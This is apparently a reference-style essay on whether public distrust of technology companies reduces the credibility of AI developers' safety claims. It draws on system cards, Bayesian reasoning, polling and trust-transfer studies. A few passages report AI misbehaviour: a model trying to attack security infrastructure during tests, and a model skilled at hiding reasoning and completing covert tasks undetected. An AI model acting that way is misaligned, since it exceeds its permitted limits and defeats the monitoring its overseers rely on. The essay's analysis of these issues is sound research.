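# Public distrust of technology companies and the credibility of AI safety claims

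## What AI safety claims are, and when a listener has reason to believe one

An AI safety claim is a statement by an AI developer about the risk of a system or how the developer manages that risk. The most important claims come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These companies know far more about their models than anyone outside does, because they train the models, run most of the tests and decide what to publish. So a person who wonders whether a new model is safe enough to use, or to exist at all, mostly has to start from what its developer says publicly.

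Many of those people have heard technology companies make promises before, about privacy for instance, and have seen some of those promises fail. Does that history make them less likely to believe AI companies, and if so, are they making a mistake?

### Who claims what, and to whom

The most detailed claims appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages. Its topics include whether the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, how it handles harmful requests, and whether it works around the controls placed on it. A card is usually backed by a safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Examples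 include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Public pledges and executives' statements tend to be shorter and less specific.

Audiences for AI safety claims want to know different things. A user may only want to know whether to paste a confidential contract into a chatbot. A voter has to decide whether the industry needs stricter rules, and an insurer has to price the risk. Regulators want to know whether a company has met its legal duties. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for them, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

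A safety claim can warn or reassure, and a company may do both within a few lines. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI warned that its model Astra was the first it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The next paragraph contains an assurance, a safety claim meant to give confidence that a system or practice is safe enough: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

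By itself, that sentence is a declarative assurance, which rests only on the speaker's word. Nobody outside could show it to be false, because it gives no measure for "sufficiently". OpenAI then gave test results. In tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are much better evidence than "we believe", but OpenAI ran the tests, and a reader who has only the post can't rerun them.

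A claim is verifiable when the speaker states it precisely enough, and supplies enough evidence or access, for someone else to check it. This idea owes a good deal to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report whose lead writers included OpenAI staff. The report defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear, and it criticizes claims about AI development as often too vague to assess. One of its sample claims, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified," gives a checker something to look for, but it is hard to know what would count as breaking another, a promise to act in line with society's interests.

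Anthropic, for example, states that Mythos 5.1 remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers in capability. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested the model, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that it conducted most of the other evaluations in the model's card itself.

Warnings are often easier to verify than assurances. OpenAI reported that Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws during testing, and that it was disclosing them to the maintainers. The maintainers can check whether the flaws are real, and one working exploit is enough to show that a model can hack. There is no such simple check on a claim that a model cannot hack, because its next attack might succeed however many have failed.

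### Trust and the grounds for it

Surveys and companies both tend to conflate four distinct concepts. *Trust* is willingness to depend on another party under uncertainty, based on expectations about its competence and intentions. *Trustworthiness* is how far that party deserves such dependence, whatever people think of it. *Credibility* applies only to statements. It is how far a listener treats what a speaker says as evidence that it is true. *Reliance* is the act of depending on a system or a statement, with or without trust. For example, an office worker whose employer has moved everything onto an AI system relies on it whether or not she would have chosen to.

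The standard account of why people trust a company comes from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who gave three grounds in 1995: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do right by the person who trusts, beyond what profit requires. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable. Brundage and colleagues apply the scheme to AI, arguing that a developer can suggest benevolence by adopting ethical principles, but also needs the skill and resources to act on them (ability), and enough transparency and the right incentives to ensure it follows through (integrity).

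They also point out that air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. On that view, a listener can have good reason to rely on a company without special faith in the people who run it.

### Credibility as a likelihood ratio

A company's announcement that a system is safe should persuade a listener more if the company would have been unlikely to say the same about an unsafe system.

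Let *p* be the listener's belief, before the announcement, that the system is safe. Let *a* be the chance that the company says "safe" when the system is safe, and *b* the chance that it says "safe" when the system is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

belief after the statement = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the system is safe and the company says so. The bottom adds to this the chance that the system is unsafe and the company calls it safe anyway. The speaker affects the result only through the ratio *a*/*b*, called the likelihood ratio. The listener's final odds that the system is safe should equal their starting odds multiplied by this ratio.

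In an example with invented numbers, the listener starts out 70% confident that the system is safe (*p* = 0.7) and thinks the company would almost certainly say so if it were (*a* = 0.95).

- If the listener thinks the company would probably call an unsafe system safe too (*b* = 0.9), the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and belief goes from 0.70 to about 0.71.
- If the listener thinks the company would usually own up (*b* = 0.3), the ratio is about 3.2, and belief goes from 0.70 to about 0.88.

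The words are the same in both cases, and so is the system. In the first case the announcement is close to worthless.

An assurance can be worthless as evidence without being false. A distrustful listener who thought the system was probably safe before the company spoke still thinks so, with no less confidence. The assurance would lower that confidence only if the company were more likely to call its systems safe when they were unsafe than when they were safe, and it's hard to think of a company like that. So "I don't believe them" is usually best understood as "they would say that either way". If a poll shows that people distrust a company's assurances, it doesn't follow that they think its products are dangerous.

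Two different failings can raise *b*. A company may call an unsafe system safe because its tests missed the danger, or because the tests found the danger and the company kept quiet. If *d* is the chance that testing reveals the danger, *h* is the chance that the company then admits it, and a company that finds nothing always says "safe", then *b* = 1 − *dh*. A perfectly honest company whose tests catch one danger in ten has a *b* of 0.9. So does a company that catches nine in ten and admits to one in nine of those. A listener learns equally little from either company's claim that a system is safe, although the first company lacks ability and the second lacks integrity (or benevolence).

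The ability half deserves more attention than it gets, because discussions of trust in companies easily turn to lying. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If that is right, *d* could fall as models improve, which would make even an honest developer's assurances less valuable.

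A warning can change a listener's belief more than an assurance can. With the same numbers and *b* = 0.9, belief falls from 0.70 to about 0.54 if the company declines to call the system safe, whereas its assurance would raise belief by only one point. The fall is larger because the company nearly always gives an assurance, so withholding one is informative. However, a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's ability, and a company that gains customers by sounding alarmed might issue such warnings about safe systems too. The warning is stronger evidence if the company gives something up by issuing it. OpenAI reported delaying parts of Astra's development and release and restricting its most advanced cybersecurity functions, which are real sacrifices, although here too the public has mainly OpenAI's account to go on.

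A listener can also learn about *b* by watching whether a company's statements change when the facts do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that the earlier model Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty raised by recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A company that would say "very low" regardless of the evidence would not have made that change. But the change was only one step on a verbal scale, and it came after the incidents were known, so a listener learns less from it about what the company would do with a problem that only its own staff had seen.

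How confident a listener needs to be depends on the decision. Brundage and colleagues paraphrase the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trusting someone as thinking it probable enough that they will act beneficially, or at least not harmfully, to consider cooperating with them. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may accept a probability of 0.71. A regulator weighing a small chance of catastrophe would presumably want far more than 0.88, and no realistic assurance from the company alone could raise the probability that high.

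None of this determines what *b* should be for any actual company, because the formula takes the listener's estimate as given. That estimate can be too generous to a persuasive company or too harsh on an honest one in a disreputable industry. Trust calibration, the match between how much people trust something and how trustworthy it is, has its own research literature.

### Falling trust before generative AI

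Someone who has never dealt with an AI company can estimate *b* from the record of older technology companies. Two episodes stand out. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance, including a programme that obtained users' communications from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other firms. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers, but secrecy rules limited what they could disclose, and users could not check their denials. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the quiz app that collected it. Facebook had learned of the problem in 2015 and had relied on declarative assurances, given in writing, that the data had been deleted.

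Polling only partly supports a link between these scandals and public distrust. Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Pew's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) shows that 70% answered "positive" in 2012 and 71% in 2015, so the Snowden disclosures had no visible effect on this measure. By July 2019 the positive share had fallen to 50%, and the negative share had risen from 17% to 33%. Cambridge Analytica falls within that period, but Pew published no reading on technology companies between 2015 and 2019 that could date the drop more precisely. Pew's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*, which announced the 2019 result, does not attribute the drop to any single scandal. It notes similar declines in both parties and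 cites an earlier survey in which 55% said technology companies had too much power and influence and 72% thought it likely that social media sites censor political views on purpose. Gallup/Knight's *Techlash?* describes a separate Gallup series on the internet industry, in which positive views fell from 60% to 43% over the same years.

Pew then changed from telephone to online interviews, so its later figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. An online poll that began only a week after the 2019 telephone poll ended put the positive share at 58%, eight points higher. In the online polls, that share fell modestly to 52% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then partly recovered to 53% in January 2024. The dip came largely from Republicans, whose positive share fell from 58% to 38% between 2019 and 2021 before rising to 49%. The question is also a loose guide to credibility, because people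 can think an industry is bad for the country and still believe what it tells them, or think it is good for the country and not believe it.

Gallup asks about something closer to trust, people's confidence in institutions, and confidence in large technology companies has continued to fall. The yearly figures in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) show that the share of people with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in these companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 20% in June 2026. With about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of four points, the latest drop, from 24% in 2025, could be noise, but the fall since 2020 is too large to be.

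Americans have lost confidence in other institutions too. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that average confidence across 14 long-tracked institutions, from Congress and the courts to banks and newspapers, is 27%, one point above the record low. Confidence has trended down since 1979 through a few steep drops, in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and has rarely recovered fully. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) adds that Americans have also come to trust each other less. This general decline may explain all of the six points that technology companies lost between 2020 and 2022, when the average of Gallup's 14 figures fell from about 36% to 27%. It doesn't explain the six points they have lost since, because the average has held steady. But that later loss overlaps with the arrival of generative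 AI, so it is a poor measure of the distrust that AI companies inherited.

All of these figures are American, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. According to FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*, Gallup's international trends show no universal decline in confidence, and the United States, Britain and France are exceptions. Americans who doubt a company's word also have less trust in government regulation to fall back on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%.

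## The view that distrust of platforms and institutions carries over to AI

Anthropic was founded in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first mass-market product, in late 2022. Neither company was involved in the surveillance that Snowden disclosed or in the Cambridge Analytica affair. At first, a listener estimating *b*, the chance that one of these companies would call an unsafe system safe, had little evidence specific to that company.

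One explanation of low trust in AI companies is that people judged them by what they already thought of technology companies, governments and experts. If so, some of the disbelief in AI companies' assurances is due to the bad reputation of these other groups, not to anything the AI companies did. There is good evidence that trust and distrust can spread in this way, but much weaker evidence that they spread to AI companies' safety claims.

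### Why a reputation might spread

In trust transfer, people extend their trust or distrust of a known party to a new one linked with it. This is a natural shortcut when they can't judge the new party directly. Few members of the public can test a language model for dangerous behaviour, but most adults have a view on whether their government is competent or whether big companies tell the truth. In *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, Wang and Zhu (2026) describe trust as moving from a familiar source to a related target, and say the transfer is stronger when the connection between the two is more obvious.

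That condition implies that carry-over should differ between AI companies. Google and Meta build AI models and also run platforms whose past conduct people remember, so a listener can reuse the *b* they already had. Anthropic has only the category "tech company" in common with those firms. Someone who classes it that way would transfer distrust to it, while someone who thinks of it as a research laboratory might instead transfer their opinion of university scientists.

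Britain's experience with genetically modified (GM) food is a possible precedent. In the early 1990s, ministers told the public that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996, the government announced that people had probably caught a related disease from eating beef. GM food reached British shops the same year, and officials assured the public that it was safe, as they had with beef. *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing from the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, discusses the two controversies together. But it also lists problems such as the narrow remit of regulators and an inaccurate picture of public opinion, either of which could have caused trouble over GM food even without BSE.

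Bad news may also affect trust more than good news. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 7. Items meant to lower trust, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had much larger effects than items meant to raise it, such as a year without reported problems. The only favourable item with a substantial effect was the creation of a local advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic used the term "asymmetry principle" for the finding that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

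This asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose a well-run plant has a 2% chance of a scandal in any given year and a badly run plant has a 20% chance (the numbers are invented). A scandal is then ten times as likely at the bad plant, but a quiet year is only about 1.2 times as likely at the good one, because most years are quiet at both. It would take more than eleven quiet years to cancel out one scandal, so a technology company that had a scandal in 2018 would not have regained the lost trust when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and people might also have trusted similar companies less.

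Later research also found the asymmetry but complicated it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, found that negative events had the greater impact in a survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Existing attitudes toward technology companies may therefore carry over to AI in either direction, leading people who distrust the companies to discount good news about an AI developer and people who trust them to discount scandals.

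How people say they would react to an invented headline also differs from how opinion changes after a real one. The Snowden disclosures had no visible effect on Pew's polling about technology companies, and Republicans' opinion of those companies partly recovered after 2021. The asymmetry principle therefore describes a tendency, and it can't by itself show that old scandals were still lowering trust when AI companies began making safety claims.

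### Do people who trust institutions also trust AI?

If trust transfers, people who trust the institutions around AI should trust AI more. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, tested this with online surveys of 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in artificial intelligence from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Completely"), and the average was 2.48 in the UK and 3.41 in Japan.

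Respondents also rated their trust in the government, in university scientists and in people generally, again from 1 to 7. Pickering and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how much trust in AI rises with each extra point of these other kinds of trust, among people of similar age, sex, education, political position, household finances and willingness to take risks. In further models they added three attitudes to AI, one at a time: self-efficacy (feeling that one knows how AI can help), fear of AI, and optimism about it.

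| Extra trust in AI for each extra point of trust in... | Japan, before adding attitudes to AI | Japan, after | UK, before adding attitudes to AI | UK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.102 |
| University scientists | 0.294 | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.097 |
| People in general | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.094 |

None of these associations is plausibly due to sampling chance, and together they are fairly large. If one Japanese respondent gives the government, scientists and other people a 2 each, and an otherwise similar respondent gives them a 6 each, the fuller model predicts that the second will rate AI about two points higher. In the UK, the predicted difference is about 1.2 points.

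The Japanese figures hardly change as the controls are added. In the UK, the figure for government falls with each control, from 0.163 to 0.136 with self-efficacy, 0.118 with fear and 0.102 with optimism, a total drop of more than a third. The figure for scientists falls by almost as much. The last model uses a question about whether AI will replace the respondent's own job, so it covers only people in work. All three kinds of trust remain significant predictors in that model in both countries.

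The British decline is hard to interpret. Trust in scientists may make people optimistic about AI, and that optimism may lead them to trust it. If so, controlling for optimism hides part of the effect. Alternatively, a cheerful temperament may produce both the optimism and the trust in institutions, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Either way, controlling for optimism would probably have weakened the association, because the optimism scale includes comfort with AI in daily life, which is almost the same thing as trust in AI.

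People's attitudes to AI itself clearly matter too, especially in Britain. The British model accounts for 16% of the variation in trust in AI without these attitudes and 38% with them. In Japan, adding them raises the figure only from 21% to 27%.

Trust in institutions also does not explain why Japanese respondents trusted AI more than British respondents did. The Japanese trusted their government somewhat more than the British did (3.36 against 2.85), but they had less trust in scientists (4.19 against 4.76) and in other people (3.12 against 3.52). If each point of trust counted for as much as it does in the first Japanese model, these differences together would put Japan's trust in AI about 0.14 points below the UK's, but it was 0.93 points above.

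For the question of whether distrust of platforms carries over, the most important figure is missing. The surveys asked about trust in private firms, but Pickering and colleagues did not include the answers in their models. They didn't ask specifically about technology companies' honesty, or whether respondents believed anything that an AI developer had said about safety. Someone could give AI a 2 because chatbots make mistakes, or because they fear for their job, and still believe every word of a system card. (People may also trust a chatbot more than the company that makes it.)

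Some people may just be more trusting than others. A person who gives high ratings to the government, scientists and AI may be showing a general tendency to trust, rather than carrying trust over from one to another. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) mentions earlier findings of moderate to strong correlations between trust in institutions that have no direct link, such as major companies and the civil service. Pickering and colleagues partly address this by including trust in other people, and the results for government and scientists hold. But a single question is a rough measure of a general tendency to trust, and it doesn't account for respondents who prefer the upper end of a scale.

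The same surveys could provide a better test, because they also measured trust in the police and the media. If trust carries over between things people see as linked, trust in private firms should predict trust in AI better than trust in the police does. If some people are just more trusting in general, the two should predict it about equally well. Pickering and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run this comparison.

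Wang and Zhu found a similar association for AI in Chinese public services, but most of their data come from 936 citizens simulated with Anthropic's language model Claude. They built the expected relationships into the simulation, so the simulated citizens were likely to show them. Their human data come from a pilot with 182 students in public administration and related fields. Among students who perceived the same level of risk, those with one standard deviation more trust in public institutions had about 0.36 standard deviations more trust in the AI service described to them. Students with more trust in institutions also perceived less risk, which indirectly adds roughly 0.12 standard deviations.

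Those are respectable numbers for a small study, though part of the association may come from overlap in the questionnaire. Wang and Zhu define trust in the AI service partly as a judgement that it will "remain institutionally governable", so students rated the authorities in both sets of questions. People who study public administration may also be more likely than most to judge a service by the agency that runs it.

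All such surveys also have trouble establishing the direction of causation. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined this problem in *Trust in risk regulation* (2005), using three sets of data on British opinion about GM food. In what they call the causal chain account, people find GM food acceptable because they trust the regulators. In the associationist account, people have a general feeling for or against GM food and express it again when asked whether they trust the regulators. The data favoured the associationist account, as stated trust looked more like a consequence of accepting GM food than a cause.

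How much this objection matters for AI depends on the question asked. Dislike of AI is unlikely to lower anyone's trust in people generally, and it probably has little effect on their opinion of university scientists, so Pickering and colleagues' results are fairly safe. The objection applies much more strongly to polls about AI companies. Someone who finds AI frightening has an obvious reason to think badly of the firms that build it, and could say they distrust those firms without having thought about Facebook.

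Collins and Jones have experimental evidence that opinions of AI can affect opinions of institutions. Between July 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, they collected 18,758 responses from Americans to one-question surveys. In a typical survey, some respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the people in charge of American companies to do what is best for society. Others, chosen at random, answered the same question about companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The mention of AI lowered average trust in companies from 3.76 to 3.34. It also lowered trust in police precincts from 4.53 to 3.73 and in hospitals from 4.38 to 4.02, but slightly raised trust in government agencies, from 3.05 to 3.24.

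Some of the loss may have little to do with AI, since companies' rating fell just as far, to 3.29, when the question mentioned implicit bias training. But the average ratings of the four institutions span about one and a half points without AI and only about three quarters of a point with it. Respondents may have been combining their opinion of each institution with a lukewarm opinion of AI, which would lower the police's rating and raise the government's a little. Collins and Jones suggest that government may have gained because Americans trust it even less than they trust AI. If so, opinions of institutions and opinions of AI affect each other, and a low rating for an AI company reflects both what people think of companies and what they think of AI.

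### How far one failure spreads

Experiments on failures come closer to testing whether one party loses trust because of another's misconduct. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours in Arkansas. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Studies on other public benefits found gaps of about the same size in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology.

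Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. In a study with 502 participants, they first told everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that all participants had the same starting point. Participants still expected 0.67 points more error from a second algorithm than from a second person. They also rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than human officials (4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed the same gap as those who did badly.

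Two changes made the gap disappear. One was to tell participants that different states rely on different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The other was to say that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision.

A weakness of the design is that every participant read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, the studies don't show how far the story lowered anyone's opinion of the second algorithm, and some of the gap might be ordinary doubt about algorithms. Longoni and colleagues reply that ordinary doubt should have persisted after participants were told that algorithms differ from each other, and it didn't. That is reasonable, but participants were also told that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group at all, which is nearly an instruction not to generalise.

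In one of the studies, 400 participants rated five statements about their discomfort with technology, including that it "makes it too easy for governments and companies to spy on people", before reading about a failure. The more uncomfortable they were, the more they generalised from an algorithm's failure compared with a person's. People who scored below about 3.2 out of 5 showed no reliable gap. This fits the carry-over view well, since it suggests that people who are already uncomfortable with technology will take one AI failure as a sign of more to come. But Longoni and colleagues only measured discomfort rather than inducing it, and only one of the five statements mentions companies.

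Another result fits this view poorly. Longoni and colleagues had 299 participants read a story in which an algorithm, a person or a brand miscalculated benefits. Participants then rated how likely another of the same kind was to make a mistake. The averages were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants therefore generalized less from a brand's mistake than from an algorithm's, and no more than from a person's. This is probably because they attributed the brand's mistake to human decisions.

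The technology scandals of the 2010s also came largely from human decisions. People at Facebook, not an algorithm, chose to rely on written assurances that data had been deleted. If readers treat such choices the way these participants did, they may draw strong conclusions about Facebook but much weaker ones about OpenAI.

People seem to generalize more readily from an AI's misconduct than from a human's. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison story in which nothing goes wrong, which Longoni and colleagues lacked. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installs ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the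 assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, would be to do various immoral things.

The bad behaviour raised this rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ statistically significantly. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about much broader groups. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general barely changed (4.05 and 4.15).

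An effect of about one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single paragraph about an imaginary assistant, but it is less clear that it shows a double standard. A story about one more person should hardly change participants' opinion of humans, because they have met thousands, whereas most had met few AIs. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack the experience to hold stable moral views of AI. If that explains the effect, it should shrink as AI becomes familiar.

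Generalisation can also work in an AI's favour. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes experiments on how people judge an AI's overall performance from its results on particular tasks. People infer a lot from failure at tasks humans find easy and from success at tasks humans find hard. They may therefore underrate a chatbot's unrelated skills when it can't count the letters in a word, or overrate them when it solves a hard mathematical problem.

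These experiments make it plausible that an AI incident at one developer, such as those several companies disclosed in 2026, affects opinion of other developers' systems. This differs from the claim that distrust of platforms and institutions carries over to AI, because it concerns AI behaving badly now, and participants rated errors and morals. Manoli and colleagues did not ask whether participants trusted the company behind the chatbot or would believe its account of what went wrong.

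### Whether the speaker's record changes what people believe

Testing whether a bad reputation makes a safety message less credible requires keeping the message the same while changing what people know about the speaker. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) came close to this long before modern AI. Participants read invented news stories about a public agency dealing with a risk, and the agency responded to citizens' concerns in only some of the stories. In the first two of the three experiments, readers saw more risk when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same.

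Readers of the calmer stories may have found the agency more believable, or readers of the angry ones may have taken the anger as evidence that local people knew something. Comparing the two kinds of story can't show which of these happened. If readers do treat anger as evidence, coverage of public distrust of AI might raise people's estimate of the danger without telling them anything new about the technology. However, the people in these stories distrusted the agency that was speaking because of how it had just behaved, not because of what some other organisation had done.

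*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on policing with 4,200 respondents. Some read about a local sheriff using AI and others about the FBI, and respondents were more favourable to the sheriff. So people can respond differently to the same kind of tool depending on who uses it, as trust transfer predicts. But a sheriff and the FBI differ in size, distance and powers as well as in reputation, and respondents judged the use of AI, not a claim about its safety.

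None of these experiments measured whether people believe an AI developer's assurance that its system is safe, or tested whether reminding people of an earlier technology scandal changes their response to an AI company. A study could do both cheaply. Researchers could show everyone the same assurance, attribute it at random to Meta, Anthropic or a university laboratory, and remind half the participants of Cambridge Analytica beforehand. They would need to ask participants how likely the system is to be safe, both before and after the assurance. They would also need to ask how likely the speaker would have been to say the same about an unsafe system, which would measure *b* directly.

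Even if distrust does carry over, its effect on belief could be small, because many people may already expect any company to praise its own product. Take again the listener who starts out 70% confident that a system is safe, with *a* at 0.95. If this listener already puts *b* at 0.9, the assurance raises their confidence only to 71%. If memories of Facebook pushed *b* up to 0.95, the assurance would leave their confidence at 70%, a difference of one percentage point. The effect is larger for a listener who puts *b* at 0.3. The assurance would raise their confidence to 88%, but only to 79% if the same memories pushed *b* to 0.6. Inherited distrust would therefore do most harm to a company that people were otherwise ready to believe.

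## The view that people judge the tool apart from its maker

Perhaps people form their view of an AI system mainly by using it, and low trust in its maker has little effect on that view. A company's word matters less to people who can find things out for themselves. For example, someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has a fair idea of how often it gets a spreadsheet formula wrong.

In Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026), researchers who study public opinion of AI point out that people already trust their cars more than they trust carmakers. Participants in their surveys often explained that a chatbot has no agenda, ambition or obvious reason to mislead them, which few people would say about a company.

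### How people rate chatbots and the companies behind them

Those researchers work for the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that ran seven rounds of an international survey called Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries answered questions about AI. Banks (2025) explains in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* that the recruitment company Prolific found participants online and set quotas for each world region in proportion to its population. Participants then spent about half an hour in an online session in one of seven languages.

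The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports on a survey that asked how far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests and AI companies to do what is right. In three separate rounds, respondents trusted chatbots much more than companies. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

The published percentages differ, partly because they come from different rounds. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) covers only the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds, and its *How the World Lives with AI* draws on all seven. Agnew, the project's research director, gives the most detailed figures but does not say which round they come from.

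| Round | Trust chatbots | Trust AI companies | Trust elected representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4, May 2025 (Slachmuijlder) | 58% | about 35% | 28% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6, March to August 2025 (Collective Intelligence Project) | 50% | not given | not given |
| Seven rounds (Collective Intelligence Project) | 55% | about 34% | not given |
| Round not named (Agnew) | 56.6% | 34.6% | not given |

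The seven-round report also states that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives. This appears to misstate the round 4 result, in which 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials. Banks puts trust in elected representatives at 30%, possibly by mistaking the 30-point gap between those two figures for the share who trusted elected officials. On a separate question, 37% or 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

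If the pooled figure counts answers in the same way as the round 4 figure, only about 46% of people in rounds 3 and 6 trusted their chatbot. A 12-point swing within a few months is a reason not to rely on any single round. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), a paper from within the Collective Intelligence Project, estimates that a typical round, once reweighted to match the world's population by country, gender and age, is only as precise as a random sample of 189 people. That implies a margin of error of about seven points. The paper also finds that the survey badly underrepresents rural people. The gap in trust of 20 points or more between chatbots and companies is too large for sampling error to explain, but people who take paid surveys online may like chatbots more than the general public does. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which reports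 a British survey that also recruited through Prolific, gives some idea of how much this matters. In that survey, 92.7% of the 2,002 respondents had used a chatbot or similar tool, while an Ipsos survey cited in the paper put the share of the British public at 58%.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. A chatbot can serve its user's interests while its maker treats artists, or people whose jobs it threatens, unfairly. Someone who rated the chatbot high and the company low might be answering one question about themselves and another about society.

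A fairer comparison would ask the same question about a product and its maker. The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each of thousands of brands "to do the right thing", including ChatGPT and OpenAI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) puts ChatGPT's net trust in the United States (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) at 18 points in April 2026. The report's figures for OpenAI in March and April work out at about 9, so the product still leads its maker by about 9 points. On Agnew's international figures, which include 15.5% who distrust chatbots and 36.9% who distrust AI companies, the equivalent gap is 43 points. The two surveys cover different populations, so wording can't explain the whole difference between these gaps, but it probably explains some of it. Part of the 9-point gap may just reflect the 44% of Americans who have no opinion of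 OpenAI.

Morning Consult's international figures suggest that people's experience with ChatGPT does not fully explain how much they trust it. The product is much the same everywhere, yet its net trust ranges from 80 points in Nigeria to 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 11 points in Indonesia and fell by 6.5 in Australia. People in different countries may use ChatGPT differently or have worse alternatives to it, but their trust also seems to depend partly on things they did not learn from using it.

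### Trust can fall while use rises

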